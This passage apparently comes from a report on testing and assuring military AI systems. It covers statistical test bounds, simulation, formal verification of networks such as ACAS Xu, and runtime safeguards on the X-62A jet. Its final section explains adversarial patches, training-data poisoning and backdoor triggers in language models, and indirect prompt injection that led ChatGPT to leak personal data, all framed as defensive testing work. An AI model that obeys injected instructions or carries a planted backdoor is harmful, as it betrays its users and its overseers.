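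Combinatorial testing makes a weaker assumption, that most failures come from one condition or a few in combination. Suppose there are five conditions, such as terrain, weather, time of day, viewing angle and camouflage, with four settings each. There are 1,024 full combinations but only 160 pairs of settings, and each picture contains ten pairs, so sixteen suitable pictures can cover every pair exactly once. If the detector always fails when snow and a steep viewing angle occur together, one of the sixteen will reveal it. A failure that needs snow, a steep angle and dusk together has only a one-in-four chance of appearing, because the sixteen pictures contain only 160 of the 640 possible triples. One picture per pair can reveal a failure that always happens, but would usually miss one that happens a tenth of the time.

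The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes CODEX, a tool that measures this coverage and grew out of proof-of-concept code for Project Maven. A university partnership did the study for the Pentagon's operational test office. Testers can use CODEX to list combinations that appear in the test pictures but not in the training pictures, which is where distribution shift is most likely to cause trouble. When the team trained models and tested them this way, performance varied more on pictures with combinations missing from the training data.

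The method came from software testing and doesn't fit image testing perfectly. A software tester can write down any combination of inputs and run it, but an image tester has to find pictures that already contain the combination, and there may be none of a camouflaged launcher in snow at dusk. Testers also have to divide continuous conditions, such as angle, into categories. If "steep" covers everything from 45 to 90 degrees, a detector that fails only above 80 could pass.

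An adaptive search chooses each new test based on the results so far. The Center recommends it for electronic-warfare systems that use AI, because their test facilities typically allow only a few weeks and a couple of thousand runs. Testers start with a sparse spread of conditions and add more where errors or variations are greatest. They assume that similar conditions give similar results, so one failure suggests others nearby. They will probably miss an isolated failure in a region that looks safe.

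Testers need to correct the results of such a search before using them to estimate how often a system fails. Suppose snowy nights make up 1% of missions, but testers run 100 of their 200 trials on snowy nights because the detector does badly then. The detector fails 20 of those trials and one of the other 100, for a raw failure rate of 10.5%. Weighting each group by its share of missions gives 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.2%. The 1.2% estimate holds only while snowy nights stay at 1% of missions, and an enemy who learns of the weakness will attack on snowy nights.

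### Counting what testers already know

The 3/n bound does not account for what was known about the system before testing. In Bayesian inference, assessors estimate the probability that the system is good before the tests, then update it as results come in. But the usual form of the method requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues point out that few assessors can justify so much detail, and that when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the details they made up.

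Their remedy, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for much less. An assessor might say only, "I am 80% sure that the failure rate is below 0.1%." Infinitely many starting distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. Call the prior confidence θ, the target rate ε and the rate that testers want to claim p. After n clean tests, the worst case is that a good system fails as often as the target allows and a bad one fails only just more often than the claim:

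confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The table applies this formula to a claim that a system fails less than 1% of the time.

| Confidence, before testing, that the system fails less than 0.1% of the time | Clean tests needed to be 95% sure it fails less than 1% of the time |
|---|---|
| 20% | 479 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

Good prior evidence can save hundreds of tests, while poor prior evidence raises the requirement above the usual 299. This comparison is loose because the two kinds of confidence mean different things. The bottom row shows the risk of relying on prior confidence, since an assessor who starts out 95% sure doesn't need to test at all. In the row above, 83 clean tests take an assessor from 90% sure to 95%, but if the fair starting point was 50%, the same tests justify only 68% confidence.

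Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting figure on the share of similar systems that passed similar checks and then proved good over long use. Little such history exists for military target recognition, and Maven's results in the Philippines and Ukraine give little reason to choose a high figure.

Testers can also use earlier evidence by combining developmental and operational tests of the same system, and the Center has built applications that let them do this with their own data. The result depends on how much the developmental tests count. Suppose a system completes 200 developmental and 99 operational tests without a failure. With simple pooling, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% if the developmental tests count in full and 3% if they were too artificial to count at all. Testers have to judge how much they count by how far the conditions differed, which more tests without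 failures can't determine.

### Simulated trials and live ones

A computer can run a million simulated trials overnight, which could ease the shortage, but those trials are evidence about the real system only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. The developmental test office expects to rely more on simulation.

A simple inequality shows the limit. Suppose testers pair each live trial with a simulated copy. The system can fail live either where the copy also fails or where the copy passes, so

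live failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate at which a live trial fails and its copy passes

Ten thousand simulated runs without a failure can show that the failure rate in simulation is below 0.03%. To measure how often live results differ dangerously from simulated ones, testers need live trials. If they run 30 and every result matches the simulation, the rate of dangerous mismatches could still be as high as 9.5%, and another million simulated runs would not change that figure. Testers can strengthen the case by checking parts of the simulator separately, such as how it renders glare or radar echoes. These checks may be inexpensive, but testers then also need an argument that the parts they checked are the ones that matter.

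In the Center's study, the team built a hypersonic missile model from a published analysis and confirmed that it reproduced the published results. This check verifies that the programmers implemented the equations correctly, but it does not validate the equations against a real missile. The Center acknowledges that the team had no flight-test data to compare with and expects other hypersonic systems to have the same problem.

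*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining cheap, crude tests with expensive, realistic ones. Its example is a drone system that finds and tracks people and vehicles. Seif and colleagues made cruder versions of the test by blurring the video and using a drone with a poorer camera, and they compared the system's performance on video-game scenes and combat footage. They mapped the errors and found that most lay near the edges of the picture, so testers can look there next. They add that someone still has to measure how much the versions differ and how the differences affect performance.

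The Center then tried a method of this kind on the vision system of a self-driving car. The requirements included recognising vehicles within a set distance and working in overhead sunlight and with 5% of the picture hidden. The team ran driving simulations at several levels of realism in Unity, a game engine. It assigned each simulation a computing load based on the number of pixels, the layers of weather and any extra processing. After every test, the method chose the next by weighing its computing load against how much it would reduce uncertainty about the requirements.

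The team measured that uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when the answer is certain, and compared three ways of bringing it below 0.1:

| Way of choosing tests | Tests needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed method | 17 | 1.61 |
| Most realistic simulation only | 10 | 4.34 |
| Random choice | 12 | 3.07 |

The proposed method needed the most tests but used 63% less computing than running only the most realistic simulation, because most of its tests were crude and needed little computing. This result is useful for planning, but it is weak evidence about how well a fielded system would work, since the tests involved no camera or vehicle and the comparison counted only computing costs. The method also requires the probability that each kind of test reflects the system's real performance as an input. Ten pass-or-fail trials without a failure would not, by themselves, rule out a failure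 rate of 26%, so the method's low uncertainty must depend largely on that input. The Center recommends trying the method on a realistic acquisition programme next.

Simulation is more reliable for finding failures than for showing that they are rare. If a simulated drone flies into a power line, one live trial with a dummy line may be enough to confirm the fault, but no test that small can confirm that a million simulated successes would also occur in reality.

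### Failures too rare to test for

Many of the military image models in the public record fail so often that a small test is enough to estimate their failure rate. With a hundred independent pictures, testers can estimate the accuracy of a detector that is right 60% of the time to within about ten percentage points. Showing that failures are rare enough becomes very hard when one failure could kill people and the system makes many decisions, as in flight control.

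Some civil aircraft equipment has to fail less than once in a billion hours. In 1993, two papers argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software is this reliable. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every 10 billion hours on average. Testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They add that test programmes can rarely afford more than ten copies.

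The figures are so extreme because small risks accumulate. If a system fails on each input with probability p, its chance of failing at least once in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A flight controller that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours. To meet the target, it must fail on fewer than three inputs in a million billion. Errors add up in a similar way over the many steps of an AI agent's task.

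Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could extrapolate from how software improves as programmers remove bugs. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once 23 bugs were removed, but waiting for the 23rd to cause a failure would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that receive inputs less often can be tested in less time. If a system with the same target received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 16 days. Butler and Finelli doubt that many real-time systems could be tested this quickly, partly because testers must also decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

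Butler and Finelli argue that adding a backup system does not remove the need for so many tests either. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 inputs, and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in 10 billion. But testers cannot show that the failures are independent without observing those extremely rare joint failures. The problem is at least as serious for two image detectors trained on the same pictures, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

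The other paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after considering more kinds of evidence, including good engineering practice and redundant designs. Combining this evidence supported stronger claims, but they often still fell short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), they recall the remaining choices: do without the system, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less demanding requirement. The last would be a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise as a technical finding.

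Littlewood and Strigini say that the lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can do, though readers often credit the 1993 paper with a fixed limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt now is whether the test equipment and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each answer was correct, can be trusted. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant needed a failure probability of one in 10 million demands, and the proposed design for a later British reactor needed one in a billion.

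Some engineers consider it a dangerous self-delusion to assign probabilities to design faults, and want better engineering practice instead. Others argue that systems should be certified without a probability of failure because it is impossible to prove one. Littlewood and Strigini answer that nobody can settle which practices are safer without comparing how often the resulting systems fail. They also regret that the industry has not collected the evidence, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing while recognising that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way.

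Zhao and colleagues propose a partial solution. A self-driving car can have a simple safety subsystem that can stop it, and engineers can verify this subsystem by conventional means even though they cannot verify the neural network. This verification gives them a defensible starting confidence, which road tests can add to. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that a fairly high starting confidence could reduce the necessary test miles to a feasible number.

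For the most demanding targets, starting with some confidence in the system doesn't reduce the testing enough to make it practical. If assessors begin 90% sure that Butler and Finelli's aircraft system is ten times better than required, the formula above gives about 950,000 years of failure-free operation instead of about 3.4 million. For the test to be practical, they would have to begin so close to 95% sure that it would add almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain impractical to verify.

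More modestly, assessors can claim only as much future reliability as the record supports. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on staged deployment, in which a small fleet operates first and each period without a failure justifies a somewhat larger fleet. If assessors begin by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 1,900 missions without a failure give a 95% chance that the next 100 will also have none. This holds only if the next 100 missions resemble the earlier ones and the software stays the same. A military unit that retrains its model every few weeks, or moves it to a new theatre, may never build up such a record.

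## Can safe behaviour be proved or enforced instead of sampled?

No practical number of trials can show that a flight controller fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers have two other ways to gain confidence in a neural-network controller. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network meets a stated requirement for every input in some region. Runtime assurance adds a separate, simpler safeguard to an unproved network, which monitors the network and takes over when the network is about to break a limit.

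### Proving a property of a tiny network

To verify a network, engineers choose a region of inputs and specify a property that the output must have for every input in it. A program called a solver then looks for an input that breaks the property. If the solver finds one, the engineers have a counterexample they can run and study. If it shows that no such input exists, they have a proof that covers the whole region, including inputs that no tester would have tried. The solver can also run out of time, in which case the engineers still don't know whether the property holds.

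Suppose a tiny network decides when a drone should turn away from another aircraft. It takes the distance d and the closing speed c, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and passes them through a single rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is

score = max(0, c − d)

The drone turns if the score is at least 0.3. The engineers want to prove that it always turns when the other aircraft is near (d between 0 and 0.2) and closing fast (c between 0.6 and 1). The solver therefore looks for a d and a c in those ranges that give a score below 0.3. It takes the two halves of the ReLU separately:

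- If c − d is negative, the score is 0 and the property fails. But c is at least 0.6 and d is at most 0.2, so c − d is at least 0.4 and cannot be negative.
- If c − d is zero or more, the score equals c − d. The property fails if that is below 0.3, but it is at least 0.4.

Neither half contains a counterexample, so the property holds for the infinitely many inputs in the region. If the engineers extend the region to d = 0.4, the second half does contain a counterexample. With d = 0.4 and c = 0.6, the score is only 0.2, and the drone flies straight on.

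A network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2^300 combinations of halves, a number with 91 digits. Solvers are useful only because they can skip nearly all of these combinations. In the toy case, the solver could have skipped the first half, because the ranges of c and d already showed that the ReLU would never output zero.

### Collision advice for unmanned aircraft

The first well-known proofs about a realistic system concerned ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft computers with little memory. Researchers then trained 45 small networks as an alternative, which together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and scores five options: no turn needed, or a weak or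 strong turn to the left or right.

Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out bad advice between the simulated points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove the networks' behaviour instead. Each network has 300 ReLUs, while earlier tools could handle only about 20.

The Reluplex solver extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear inequalities. It treats the number entering each ReLU and the number leaving it as separate variables that may temporarily be inconsistent. It then fixes these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two halves only after fixing it five times. After splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs, it could often work out which half applied for each of the others from the range of its possible values.

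| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "no turn needed" stays below a threshold (low scores are best) | Proved for 41 networks, ran out of time on 4 | about 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "no turn needed" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 | about 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "no turn needed" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | about 11 hours |
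| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" again or no turn | Counterexample | about 11 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | Ran out of time | not given |

The "weak left" counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The 35 counterexamples in the second row arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The team decided that this was acceptable, so the fault was in the property, which did not describe what the developers wanted.

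Larger regions take much longer to verify. For one input, Katz and colleagues took six seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 would not alter the advice, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids extremely long searches in the worst case.

### What today's solvers attempt

Researchers have compared solvers in an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 sets of problems and eight teams. The results of the next round, held in July 2026, appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It had 30 sets, containing 3,618 problems on networks with between about a hundred and 138 million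 weights. These are some of them:

| Network | Weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated small drone | 275 | The drone returns towards a stable state |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is correct throughout a region of encounters |
| Estimator of how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays steady, or moves the right way, when sensor readings shift |
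| Two image classifiers of the transformer type | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same when every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when chosen pixels change |

The Missouri missile-site classifier, with 48 million weights, would fit within this range. But solvers may not solve every problem they attempt in the competition. Each ACAS Xu problem now has a limit of 116 seconds, though some originally took days. The organisers chose that limit to fit a six-hour budget, so it doesn't show that every problem is solved in time.

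Large language models are also transformers, but with billions of weights. To give solvers a chance, the transformer problems use networks with two or three layers and a replacement for one standard component. These networks label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and proving that their labels are stable would not correct the wrong ones.

Solvers can be wrong. The organisers of the solver competition usually don't know the right answers, so they award 10 points for a correct result, deduct 150 for an incorrect one, and include problems with hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. Second place in 2026 went to a solver that two people at Stony Brook University built in two months, largely by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. Good results in the competition are some evidence that such a program is sound, but an aviation authority would probably want more. Katz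 and colleagues suggested that solvers output proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding also causes problems. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to the boundary can pass on one machine and fail on another. For 2026, the organisers reran each counterexample on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results repeatable but does not show which are correct.

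### What a proof leaves out

Even a perfect solver would prove only the property that engineers gave it. The ACAS Xu proofs cover only the system's advice. To show that aircraft following that advice stay apart, engineers would need a further proof that includes how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

The proofs also assume that the inputs are correct. If a faulty sensor reports that the intruder is two kilometres further away than it is, the network can give the advice that engineers proved it would give, and the aircraft can still collide.

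Proof is harder for systems that use cameras, because nobody can write down the set of all pictures of a runway or a tank. One competition problem involves a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Its developers attached a second network that draws the camera picture from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. A solver can then check every combination of those numbers within a range. The proof covers only pictures the second network can draw, so if that network never learned to draw snow, the proof does not apply to a snowy taxiway. Maven's algorithms failed in Ukraine because of this kind of distribution shift.

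### A safeguard that takes over

Runtime assurance avoids most of these difficulties because it requires no proof about the network. Suppose a learned controller is flying a jet that must stay above 500 metres.

1. Ten times a second, a monitor reads the jet's height, speed and attitude and predicts how low the jet would go if the backup controller took over now.
2. A switching rule compares that lowest point with the 500-metre limit plus a margin. The learned controller keeps flying as long as the predicted point is higher.
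3. Otherwise the backup takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It is a simple controller that engineers can analyse by conventional means.

Suppose the jet must stay above 500 metres. It is at 1,000 metres, diving at 100 metres per second, and the backup needs 400 metres to pull out. The predicted lowest point is 600 metres, so the rule does not switch to the backup yet. The jet falls 10 metres between checks, and the engineers allow another 20 metres for errors, so the rule switches when the predicted lowest point reaches 530 metres. The jet is then at 930 metres. If the rule waited until the jet itself was at 500 metres, the jet would fall to 100 metres before pulling out.

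The jet would pull out in time even if the learned controller were completely untrained, provided that the altimeter is right, the monitor is running and the backup needs no more than 400 metres. If the backup needs 450, the jet sinks to 480 metres and breaks the limit. Engineers still have to prove that the monitor, the rule and the backup work, but this is much simpler than proving that a network with millions of weights is safe.

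The safeguard also has to keep working when the network fails. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of unmanned aircraft for use over cities, in which the safeguard runs independently of the unassured autopilot. Thomas (2024) describes several layers of protection for learned agents on a drone. The drone cuts off an agent that exceeds speed or altitude limits, clips its commands to a permitted range, and lets a remote pilot disable it at any time. The agent also has its own copy of the cut-off. These layers help less if they all rely on the same faulty sensor.

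Someone also has to decide which limits to monitor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applies a hazard analysis method to a neural-network flight controller with runtime assurance. Analysts list the control actions that could be unsafe, work out what could lead to each, and write requirements to prevent it. If they overlook a hazard, the monitor will not check for it.

A sudden switch can itself disrupt a mission, so some designs take control gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that mixes two commands:

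command = (1 − λ) × operator's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βm)

Here m is the smallest safety margin in the predicted backup manoeuvre, or zero if that is negative, and β sets how early the system reacts. The backup supplies 14% of the command when βm is 2, 61% when βm is 0.5, and all of it when no margin is left.

The team tested Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. The jet flew 14 test points in five flights in September 2024. The team told a human pilot to try to break the limits, and Guardrails kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of a forbidden area. Because the operator was human, the flights do not show how well the system works with a learned controller.

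Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, although the measured g-force exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. This happened because the jet didn't behave exactly like the model behind the proof, which treats the jet as a single point, ignores wind and simplifies how the controls respond. The real controls overshot. A wider margin would probably fix this. The backup also assumes that the jet is upright. A pilot can be told to respect this condition, but a learned controller in a dogfight may violate it.

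A larger margin also has drawbacks. Guardrails began to act well before the jet reached the floor, and when the pilot kept pushing down, the jet bounced gently as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the guardrails. Stronger intervention would reduce the bouncing but take more control from the pilot. In combat, an enemy who knew where a safeguard intervenes might be able to exploit it.

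### Learned controllers in a real fighter

Learned controllers had first flown the X-62A two years earlier. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, while others flew dogfights (close combat within sight of the enemy) against simulated AI opponents. The dogfighting agents were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four developers supplied them, and the team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulations.

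The jet already had a form of runtime assurance, which the school calls safety trips. The school had proven them in the late 1990s, and The Air Current reports that they monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one of these limits, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and hands control to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every test point had been low risk, meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

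With the trips in place, the evidence for safety did not depend on the agent, so AFRL's team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. After each update, the team had to gather new evidence only about how well the agent fought.

In September 2023 an AI flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, with the jets coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from collision. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights.

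As a sample, this is weak evidence. Even 21 clean flights with unchanged software would not rule out a failure rate of up to 13% per flight. Kohler also does not report how often the automatic trips disconnected the agents, and a fight with no trips is very different from one with a dozen. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) adds that the Pentagon would not say who won. The trials therefore support the claim that unproven agents can fly safely behind a proven safeguard and a watchful pilot, but provide little evidence of whether the agents were good at air combat.

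DefenseScoop also quotes a Pentagon statement that the team developed its methods "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy". Nobody had proved that the agents would behave safely, but the team trained and tested them to comply with safety requirements, such as avoiding the ground and other aircraft, and with combat training rules, including those on weapons zones and clear lines of fire.

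Later trials have given the agents more to do. BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* describes Have Remy, a project in which students at the Test Pilot School helped define the threats, judge the AI's decision logic and interpret the flight data. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes two programmes in April 2026. In Have Heat, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept an airborne target. This adds a perception problem, since a safeguard that keeps the jet from hitting the ground cannot detect when the sensor has picked out the wrong target. Have Holidays tested a third party's agent and stricter rules to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users. Kohler gives no count of flights, interceptions or broken limits for either programme, so the announcement does not show how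 reliable the agents were.

The X-62A carries a safety pilot, so its backup only has to stabilise the jet until the pilot takes over. On an uncrewed combat aircraft, the backup must also be able to bring the aircraft home or end the flight safely, possibly with damaged sensors or no radio link, and engineers will have to assure all of that.

### Goals that nobody can write as a rule

Proof and enforcement both need a rule that a computer can check. An altitude floor is a good one because the monitor only has to compare the measured height with the limit. Forbidden areas, g-force limits and minimum distances can be checked the same way. Checking whether a line of fire is clear is harder. The geometry is simple, but the system has to know where every friendly aircraft is.

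Many military requirements are not this clear. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists formal verification and runtime assurance among its methods but warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined".

For example, there is no formula for telling a soldier from a civilian in camera pixels, because the answer depends on what people are doing and why. A rule such as "a person carrying a rifle is a soldier" would wrongly include a farmer guarding his animals and miss a soldier whose rifle is out of view. It would also include a surrendering soldier, whom nobody may attack.

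If engineers trained a second network to recognise civilians and used it as the monitor, the safety claim would depend on that network, which, like any other, can fail on unfamiliar clothing or in poor light. A solver could perhaps prove that small changes to one picture would not alter the label "soldier", but the proof would hold even if the person in the picture were a civilian.

Some problems in the verification competition attempt to handle a fuzzy concept in language, using a classifier that should recognise when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The proposers took example questions, generated variations with the same meaning, turned each sentence into 30 numbers and drew a box around the results. The solver has to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The proof covers rewordings that fall inside the box but not an unusual question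 outside it. A box around pictures of known soldiers would also leave out unusual pictures of soldiers, and it might include some pictures of civilians.

Designers can enforce limits that stand in for the real goal. They can stop a weapon from firing outside a marked area, after a set time or near a listed hospital, and they can verify those limits thoroughly. Such limits reduce the harm from recognition errors but cannot prevent the errors themselves, so the weapon may still mistake a civilian inside the marked area for a target.

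## How are AI systems tested against an adversary?

Weather and terrain cause recognition errors by chance, but an enemy can look for a system's errors and cause them on purpose. Suppose a detector finds 99 of every 100 trucks in its test pictures and misses only those with a tarpaulin over the cab. Its accuracy stays at about 99% as long as covered cabs stay that rare. If the enemy learns this and covers every cab, the same detector finds no trucks.

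Testers therefore need a second figure beside the average:

- average failure rate = share of test scenes in which the system makes an error
- worst-case failure rate = share of test scenes in which the system makes an error on at least one version that the enemy could produce

The worst-case failure rate depends on what the enemy can do. No detector can find a truck that the enemy has buried, so testers have to limit which enemy actions they count for the worst case to be meaningful. If the network is small and the enemy can make only tiny changes to the input, a solver can sometimes check every allowed change. For larger systems, testers search for changes that cause failures. The failures they find give only a minimum for the worst-case rate, because a better search might find more.

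### What an enemy can change

The simplest attacks alter the input. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a DARPA official, describes noise patterns in sensor data that make a model misclassify what it sees. An attacker who cannot reach the data can change the scene instead. Turek's example is a printed sticker, or adversarial patch, that makes a model overlook a tank or label it a school bus. *APRICOT* (2019) describes patches used as decoys, designed to make detectors report objects that were not there.

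Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Someone who slips examples into the training data can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Tests on held-out data will usually miss the backdoor because the test examples do not contain the trigger. The National Academies consider testing every possible trigger intractable. If the trigger is one word from a vocabulary of 50,000, testers need 50,000 trials, and if it is an ordered pair of words, they need 2.5 billion. A trigger in a picture could have any shape, colour or position.

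ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The study found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a language model regardless of its size. The trigger made the models produce gibberish, which a user would notice immediately, so the study is weaker evidence about subtler backdoors, such as one that alters a single map reference.

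Testers cannot search for every trigger, so the National Academies suggest simulating a backdoor attack and checking whether the system's runtime monitor detects the drop in performance. This helps with attacks that degrade performance broadly, but a backdoor that hides only one type of vehicle might barely change the metrics the monitor tracks. The main protection is therefore control over who can alter the training data.

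Language models can also mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction, because they receive both the user's request and the documents they read as text. Exploiting this is called indirect prompt injection. In one experiment that ExecutiveGov recounts, ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account. This matters to intelligence agencies because they routinely read material that adversaries wrote.

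To test whether a model is vulnerable to prompt injection, testers hide a harmless instruction in a document and give the model an ordinary task, such as summarizing the document. They record whether the model follows the hidden instruction and whether it completes the task. They need both results because a filter that blocked every document would stop every attack but also prevent the model from completing the task.

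### A decal on a vehicle roof

Testers have to state what the attacker knows, what they can access and what resources they have. An attacker with full access to a model's weights can calculate which changes do the most damage, while an attacker without it may have to learn from the model's outputs. The National Academies found that attacks requiring unimpeded access are unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems, but warned that an attacker could develop an attack on a more accessible model and then use it on the real target.

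Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) define their hypothetical attacker unusually carefully in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. The attacker prints a decal and sticks it on a vehicle's roof to hide the vehicle from an aircraft overhead. The attacker has full access to two image models, and the researchers test the attack on other models to see whether it transfers.

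The team then imposed three physical limits:

- **Colour.** The team printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure what its printer could reproduce, and designed the decal within that range.
- **Size.** The decal had to fit on one flat panel of the vehicle.
- **Detail.** Each camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so a two-metre decal would span only about 36 pixels, and the camera would blur any finer pattern.

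The team also compared each decal with a control of the same size, because any large object on a roof can confuse a detector. Most of the decals' apparent success against object detectors came simply from having an object on the roof. With the control's effect subtracted, the two main designs raised the attack success rate by no more than 2.6 percentage points on any detector.

Finally, the team tested printed decals in the physical world and detected no transfer of the attack from simulation. But the trial could only establish that the success rate was below 13.3%, and the simulated rate was 12.1%, so the decals may have had no effect or may have worked as well as the simulation predicted. By the formula for clean runs, 21 independent trials without a success would give the same bound.

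*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports the opposite result from another physical test. Camouflage was projected onto 3D-printed model cars 18 centimetres long, which were photographed with a phone close to the projector. The detector missed every car. This is good evidence that the pattern can survive projection and photography, but a projector does not have a printer's colour limits, and the phone was placed to minimise distortion.

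Even a test with thousands of photographs may not cover realistic distances. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) used 4,032 photographs of seven model cars, taken in sunlight, shadow and darkness. The models were one-twelfth of full size, and the paper gives the camera distances as 5 and 10 centimetres. That is equivalent to photographing a full-size car from at most 1.2 metres away, so the results are little evidence of how the camouflage would work against a drone at several hundred metres.

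Practical limits usually weaken these attacks. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports that unconstrained patterns worked very well, but patterns that were easier to apply worked less well. Also changing the vehicle's shape recovered much of the lost effectiveness. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) notes that many existing designs are conspicuous or need colours that are hard to make with pigments and textiles.

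Shrestha and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found a similar gap between digital and physical attacks on overhead detectors. They also cite Du and colleagues, who put patches on and near real cars and reported that the attack worked. Testers should therefore take these attacks seriously, but they shouldn't use success rates from digital images to estimate what an enemy could achieve in the field.

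### Why a defence needs a new attack

An attack success rate measured on a fixed list of attacks can understate the risk, because an enemy has no reason to keep to that list. Suppose a filter stops 95 of 100 known hidden instructions, so the attack success rate is 5%. An attacker who can observe the results will discard the 95 failures and write variations on the other five, and most of these may get through.

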